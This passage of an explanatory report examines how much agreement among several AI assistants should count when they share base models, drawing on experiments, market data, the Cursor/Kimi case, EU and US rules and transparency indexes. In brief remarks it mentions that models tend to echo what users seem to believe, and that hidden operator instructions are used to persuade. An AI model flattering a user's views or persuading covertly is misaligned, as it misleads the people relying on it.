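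Few people corrected for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of participant to the answers of 94 people. In that model, about 17% of people corrected almost completely. The answers of the other 83% were, on average, about four-fifths of the way from the right figure to the one they would have reached by ignoring the overlap. In a model with three types, the share who corrected almost completely was 14%. Tripling the rewards didn't help, and people got no better over ten rounds.

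Most participants could probably have done the arithmetic. In a simpler version of the task, the median participant corrected completely, although answers still varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people mainly do not notice the problem or do not think it through, and that drawing their attention to the overlap and the original estimates has a large effect.

People also made this mistake outside this abstract task. In an earlier version of the paper, participants traded assets worth the unknown number, and prices were too high or too low, in the direction that double-counting would push them. People also double-counted when they estimated Germany's economic growth from two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts.

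In the container task, double-counting does no harm on average, because A's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If A always leaned the same way, the errors would not cancel. People who gave A 62.5% of the weight would take on two and a half times as much of its slant as people who gave it 25%.

### When agreement points the wrong way

Sometimes agreement is a reason to believe the opposite. In *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) tested how people handle a version of the paradox of unanimity. Under their 2020 plan, people see three balls drawn from an urn and guess whether the urn is red or blue, which are equally likely. Three-fifths of the balls in each urn match its colour. If the urn is red, there is a 50% chance that someone has rigged the draw so that all three balls are blue.

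A person who sees two blue balls and a red one should guess blue, and will be right 75% of the time. A person who sees three blue balls should guess red, and will be right 71% of the time. Three blues come up 53% of the time when the urn is red, mostly because of the rigging, and only 22% of the time when it is blue. Someone who ignores the rigging will guess blue after seeing three blues, and will be right only 29% of the time.

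Participants did poorly overall, and groups were about as accurate as individuals. In the groups, each of three members saw one ball, could tell the others its colour, and then voted. Dishonesty within groups can't be the main explanation, because individuals saw all three balls and still did badly. Participants also knew exactly how the draw could go wrong and how often. A user whose assistants all agree on a contested question lacks this information, so she will probably find it even harder to tell when unanimity is suspicious.

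### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform and working in Japanese. Each person used short profiles to make 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. In the main study, 260 of them gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

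People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice, and every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. On the income task, people were right 70.6% of the time after hearing from one adviser and 73.7% after hearing from three. On the dating task, the median score was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

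These gains are modest. Someone who copied a single adviser every time would have scored 70%, more than the median person scored on dating even with three advisers. The experiment doesn't show that five advisers are worse than three. Each group had only about 30 people, and on dating the improvement with five advisers narrowly missed statistical significance.

The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots like ChatGPT or Claude. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week. The trees for each task came from one random forest, a method that builds many trees from random samples of the same data, in this case 500 profiles. GPT-4o then put each tree's main reasons into ordinary language. Tsuchiya and Baba presented the advisers as independent, even though they shared training data and GPT-4o wrote all their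 explanations. The experiment is better evidence of how people react to agreement and disagreement than of how much commercial chatbots improve on one another.

The table shows how often people who had at first disagreed with the majority of their panel switched to its answer.

| Advisers' vote | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
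| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Under List's rule for equally accurate, independent voters, the strength of a vote depends only on its margin, so 3–2 is as strong as one adviser's word and 4–1 is as strong as 3–0. But people switched less often when more advisers dissented, even if the margin was the same. They seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself, or to the majority's share of the panel. Some of this may be sensible, because a close vote can be a sign of a hard case, on which every adviser is less reliable. The rows also compare different people and different cases, so the pattern is only suggestive.

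Tsuchiya and Baba found that accuracy didn't improve after a 3–2 vote, and they attribute this to confusion and too much information. Some participants did say that disagreement confused them. But a 3–2 vote contains little information, so even someone who used it perfectly would have gained little. Participants also became less confident after these votes, which was reasonable.

People relied too much on unanimous panels. The clearest evidence comes from panels of three, in cases where the person initially disagreed with most or all of the panel. On the income task, people switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. With one dissenter, they switched to the majority's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. A dissenter therefore made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely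 to accept right ones. On the other two tasks, people followed a unanimous panel about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign the votes at random, so unanimous cases may also have been easier or harder than the rest, but the income results suggest that unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. People who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched 84% of the time, but their final answers were right only 57% of the time. The panel was therefore right in at most 73% of these cases, even assuming it was right in all of the 16% where people didn't switch. If the person and the advisers had all erred independently at their average rates, the panel would have been right about 88% of the time. Shared training data could explain the difference, as could profiles that mislead both people and programs.

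In a second study, with another 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the panel. It changed some impressions, and one participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

Tsuchiya and Baba also cite *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), a study of how a second opinion affects people's reliance on an AI's first recommendation. It doesn't directly address the pressure to follow a majority, because two advisers can only agree or tie. A user who gets two different answers must choose between them or look for something else to break the tie.

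### Forming judgements separately

People who read an AI's answer before settling on their own can no longer give an independent opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is asked only when her vote could change it.

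Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements of skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. In all ten, voting was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The researchers simulated the votes by recombining answers people had already given, rather than having people work this way.

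The comparison also gives voting an advantage, because voting used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. An organisation that can pay for a second person could instead give both people the AI's advice, and the comparison doesn't show whether that would work better than voting.

Voting helped mostly because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who judged the case afresh to break the tie agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But voting did worse when the AI was wrong. People rejected mistaken advice that contradicted them 80% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker went against the AI only 47% of the time, presumably because people often made mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

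The AI in these data was right 77% of the time. Compared with showing people the advice, voting scored about 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and about 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. If those figures held at other levels of accuracy, voting would lose its advantage if the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. A slanted assistant could be that inaccurate on the subjects of its slant, even if it is accurate in general.

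Voting also requires people to have some skill at the task. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and succeeded only 51% of the time without help. When the AI explained its advice on those reviews, showing people the advice worked better than voting in three of the conditions tested.

The student in Athens could use part of this method by writing down what she thinks before she opens an assistant, and by asking a friend for an opinion before telling him what the assistant said. She could more easily use a second assistant as the tiebreaker, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. She should at least ask it in a new conversation without pasting in the first answer, because models tend to give answers that match what the user seems to believe.

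### Products that show or merge several answers

Tsuchiya and Baba mention TeamAI, a product that lets a user send one prompt to several models and compare the answers side by side. This format shows disagreement clearly and preserves each answer's wording, so a careful reader can spot an odd detail or a mistake that two models share. But reading several long answers takes time, and separate columns under different names can make related models look like independent sources.

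A product can save time by having a model merge the answers into one, but the user can't see whether the models were unanimous or split three to two unless the merged answer includes this. The merging model may also favour answers that match its own slant. If the merged answer leaves out the only model that disagreed, the user loses a warning that might have kept her from relying too much on the others.

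Tsuchiya and Baba suggest two compromises. A product could arrange the models' reasons for easier comparison, or it could have the models debate and then show either their agreed answer or a summary of the arguments on each side. They warn that too much filtering would hide disagreement that users need to see. Another drawback of debate is that models may agree because they have read one another's answers. Agreement after a debate is then weaker evidence than agreement before it, unless models are more likely to change their answers when they are wrong than when they are right. Showing each model's answer from before the debate lets users see which models changed position.

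### Telling people that sources are related

Consulting several advisers slightly improved accuracy on two of the three tasks that Tsuchiya and Baba studied. It also required more reading, lowered participants' confidence when the advisers disagreed, and drew them strongly towards unanimous answers that were sometimes wrong. Users can reduce these drawbacks by treating disagreement as a reason to check further and agreement as only modest support. To do so, they need some idea of how closely the models are related, which the participants did not have.

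With a small change to their design, Tsuchiya and Baba could test whether it helps people to know that their advisers are related. They would tell half of the participants that the advisers came from one random forest and had learned from the same 500 profiles, and tell the rest nothing. If the information helped, the informed participants would give less weight to unanimous panels. A fuller test would include some panels of unrelated advisers, to check that participants still gave those panels appropriate extra weight.

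The experiments with human and computer sources suggest that how a product shows users which base model produced each answer would matter a great deal. People double-counted even when they could see the overlap, but did better when the task was simple or when something drew their attention to the original estimates. A small label naming the base model under each of three answers may therefore do little. A product could instead group the answers from one base model and count them as a single vote, so that users don't have to correct for the overlap themselves. This would slightly undercount related models that can sometimes catch each other's mistakes, but the error would probably be smaller than if they were counted as three votes.

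## What users are told about the model behind a product

A product's developers can group related answers into one vote only if they know which base model wrote each one. That information is often public, but rarely where an ordinary user would look, and the law seldom requires a company to put it there.

### How many models lie underneath

Many companies that sell AI products don't train a large model themselves. They pay a model maker for access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an investment firm's report on business spending, puts Anthropic's share of this market at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. On Menlo's figures, the market in 2026 was as concentrated as one with about 2.5 equal-sized suppliers, down from about 3.6 in 2025 (the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares). Even 2.5 probably overstates how many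 independent opinions the market offers, since models from different companies share many of their errors.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic. A rival investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. The surveys could both be accurate, because a16z's is older and covered 100 executives at very large companies. But each firm's figures favour the company it invested in, so the ranking deserves some doubt. The firms have less reason to slant the combined share of the top three, and they roughly agree on it. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take 89% of spending in 2026, compared with Menlo's 95%.

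The market looks much less concentrated by a different measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, uses data from OpenRouter, a platform where developers can choose among hundreds of models. In July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of usage, and the market was as concentrated as one with 8.7 equal suppliers. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch, and it measures text processed rather than money spent, which gives cheap open models more weight. Menlo estimates that such models account for 19% of business use but only 4% of spending.

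Neither measure counts the people who read the answers. According to Menlo, software agents now generate 80% of the text on OpenRouter, and coding is the largest category of spending on AI applications. A popular app for short factual questions would add little to either measure.

Among open models, which anyone can download, *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen was the base for at least 40% of new adapted models between May 2025 and March 2026. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were each the base for about 10%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half of the open-model market. Both can be true because many of the new developers probably publish adaptations of someone else's model. A user who compares answers from several small developers may therefore be comparing versions of Qwen.

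岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. The figures come from Menlo's survey of nearly 400 decision-makers.

### Assistants that run on another company's model

Some of the largest arrangements are public. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, which Google (2026) published, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be "based on Google's Gemini models" and would help power a more personalised Siri. GadgetGuy's *Siri to get new lease on life* notes that the statement was on Google's blog but not in Apple's online newsroom, where an iPhone owner would be more likely to look. Someone who checks an answer from the new Siri against Gemini may be comparing closely related models. It is hard to judge how closely related they are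 because the statement doesn't specify how much Apple changes the model.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) lists a March 2026 announcement by Microsoft that the preview of its AI product Copilot Cowork runs on Anthropic's technology. Musk also plans to use Claude in a Grok product, which would put Anthropic's models behind two brands that compete with its own.

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, didn't name the base model when it released Composer 2 in March 2026. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer called Fynn found it within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that could read it. The traffic included a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, soon confirmed that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that not naming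 it had been a mistake. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it again, so the same method would probably not work on a later model.

Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor did the rest of the training itself. That is a reason to expect Composer 2 to write code differently from Kimi, but a much weaker reason to expect different answers about Taiwan, a subject Cursor had little cause to retrain.

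A licence can require a company to name its base model, but only under narrow conditions. The licence for Kimi K2.5 requires a commercial product to display Kimi's name prominently only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Naming a product's base model doesn't tell users which other models produced its training data. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many AI-written training exercises. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor didn't disclose which model wrote them.

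### What European law makes visible

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that the duty applies to AI systems rather than models, so it also covers a company that builds its product on someone else's model. But the company doesn't have to name that model. The student in Athens already knows that her three assistants are AI systems, so Article 50 doesn't help her find out whether they are related.

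The official guidance on Article 50 arrived late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By early November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in more than twenty languages.

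Article 50 also requires AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in what they generate. The EU postponed this requirement for existing products through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council adopted on 29 June, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*. Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the new deadline as 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the marks survive copying, they could help users who check answers on the web. The student might find an article that agrees with her assistant, and a browser that read the mark could warn her that an AI wrote it. She would then know not to count it as a human historian's view, although the mark needn't identify the model.

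The Act's most useful document for tracing a model's lineage is the summary of training data that Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to publish, though few users will ever open it. The Commission's template covers the main web domains the maker collected text from, any existing model that the new one modifies, and any models on the market whose output was used in training. A properly completed summary would therefore reveal both a borrowed base model and distillation. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

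This duty falls on model makers, however, and a company that only writes a system prompt for another company's model isn't one. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that retrains a model normally becomes a maker if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing as went into Kimi. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to provide a summary that names Kimi. A company that retrains Qwen only lightly would not have to provide a summary.

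Article 53 also requires model makers to give companies that build on their models documentation covering what the model can do, its limits and some details of its training data. The Act protects trade secrets in this exchange and exempts most free open-source models. The companies that receive the documentation have no duty to pass it on to users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes that the Act requires little public disclosure from model makers. The accompanying code of practice only encourages its signatories to consider publishing more.

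### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has addressed slant through government purchasing. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

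The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Under the guidance, an agency should at least get the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a document describing the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. The agency can also ask for more, such as details of training and tests for bias.

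These documents could reveal a good deal about slant, but they go to the agency that buys the model, and the order doesn't require vendors to make them public. The order's definition of neutrality isn't itself neutral, since its main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion and it gives no comparable example from the right. The order is evidence that American makers have a financial reason to move in one direction, but it doesn't show that any of them has. Brookings found little change in most chatbots as politics in Washington changed.

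### What companies publish voluntarily

Many makers publish a system card or model card with each new model. These cards mostly cover what the model can do, its risks and how it was tested. Wan and colleagues found that they generally lack essential information about the model itself, such as its size and components.

Some makers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These rules describe the company's aims, which helps outsiders notice when a model falls short. If a company's rules call for even-handedness and an audit finds that its model favours one side, the slant is probably a failure of training rather than a policy, though the user gets the same slanted answer either way.

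The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best overall picture of these disclosures. In its 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the test was harder: 55 of the questions were new and only 9 were unchanged. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit information about themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. Apple and Microsoft, which both sell assistants that use other companies' models, declined.

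The table shows nine of the companies. The third column covers any model the flagship derives from, including one used as a teacher in distillation. The last column gives the share of points for publishing how the model should behave, including a system prompt.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Discloses what its flagship derives from | Rules of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | 100% |
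| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | 100% |
| Google | 41 | No | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | No | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes | 75% |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes | 50% |
| Mistral | 18 | No | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | No | 75% |

A company can get a "no" without hiding a borrowed model. Google and OpenAI are known for training their own, and may not have said so in enough detail to earn the point. The table shows that most companies are more open about how a model should behave than about what went into it. The average score for the properties of training data was only 15%.

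At most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed which languages their training text was in. That would be among the most useful facts for the student, who suspects that Greek documents have influenced the answers she gets. A company can earn the point for its system prompt by publishing the one it uses in a single product. Users of other products based on the same model don't learn what instructions those products give it.

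The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, so they are better evidence of each company's habits than of what it discloses today. Open weights don't guarantee full disclosure either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

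The disclosure users see most often is the list of links in an answer. If two assistants cite the same page, the user can count it as one source without knowing anything about the models. But a link rarely comes with information about who owns the site, as NewsGuard's test of partisan websites showed.

### Comparing four disclosures

The disclosures differ in which mistakes they help a user to avoid.

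| What users learn | What they can correct for | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | Taking it for a person | Its maker, its slant and its relation to other products |
| Which base model it uses | Counting related answers twice, and slants that audits have found in that model | What later training and instructions changed |
| What instructions it has | A slant the operator asked for | How far the model obeys, and slants from training |
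| Which sources it used | A slanted page, or one that several assistants share | Pages the search left out, and what the model absorbed in training |

European law requires nearly every chatbot to tell users that it is an AI, but this is the least useful disclosure for someone who has deliberately opened an AI assistant. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion, while revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect.

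An operator's instructions are probably the most useful disclosure for someone judging a single answer, at least where the operator has something to sell or promote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a template. Those rules, which don't cover chatbots, require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to choose its audience, to explain how.

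For someone comparing several answers, the base model matters more, because it helps show, more directly than any other item in the table, how much their agreement should count. The model's name also lets a user look up audits, which test models such as DeepSeek-R1 but rarely the smaller products built on them. The name has to include the version, since a slant can change between versions.

Users learn the most from knowing both the sources and the base model. If the student's three assistants cite different pages but all run on Gemini, they could still share whatever slant Gemini has in choosing and summarising those pages. If they run on unrelated models but all cite one Greek newspaper, their agreement mostly reflects what that newspaper reported.

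### Objections to telling users more

Companies often call such details trade secrets, but that is a weak reason to hide the name of a base model, which reveals nothing about how to build one. Apple and Google announced theirs, and Cursor confirmed its own within hours of being found out. The objection is stronger for training data, where companies also fear copyright lawsuits, and for system prompts, which may contain instructions for stopping abuse. Wan and colleagues answer that openness is largely a matter of choice, since IBM earned every available point on data and computing. This is only partly convincing, because IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about data and may have less to lose than the makers of the most popular assistants. A company with a real secret could still publish the parts of its system prompt that concern sponsors or political topics and show the rest to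 an auditor.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw the "AI-generated" label correctly remembered it, which is evidence against the objection that people ignore labels. The label seems to have failed because it told them something they already knew, since 29.5% of the people who saw no label thought they had seen one. The study still gives some reason for caution about better labels, because people saw the disclosure only once and might stop noticing it with repetition.

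A more serious problem is that users may misread what they are told. A user who learns that a coding tool is based on Kimi might distrust its code because Kimi is Chinese, although the evidence of slant in Chinese models mainly concerns China. She might also assume that two products with the same base model always agree. A short note beside the answers explaining what the base model implies about them could prevent some of these mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested one. Much of the benefit of disclosure doesn't require ordinary users to read it. One developer read a model name, and the news spread to people who follow Cursor. Auditors, journalists and comparison sites can use information about base models in the same way, and a product that shows several answers can group them by base model.

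The hardest objection to answer is that makers would be describing their own slant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the operator reports, and conclude that it should be binding and open to audit. Operators also have a motive to mislead, because people who learned that a chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade them found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

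It is best to ask companies for facts that outsiders can check, rather than for ratings of their own fairness. If a company denies that its product uses a certain base model, researchers can test whether the two give the same wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did with the Google and Writer models. A match is a good reason to demand an explanation, though it isn't proof. Users can also open the pages an answer cites. A company's claim to be even-handed is much harder to check, because auditors first have to agree on what a neutral answer is, so the claim should count for little until outsiders have tested it. A company that admits its model has a slant deserves more belief, since it has little to gain by making one up.
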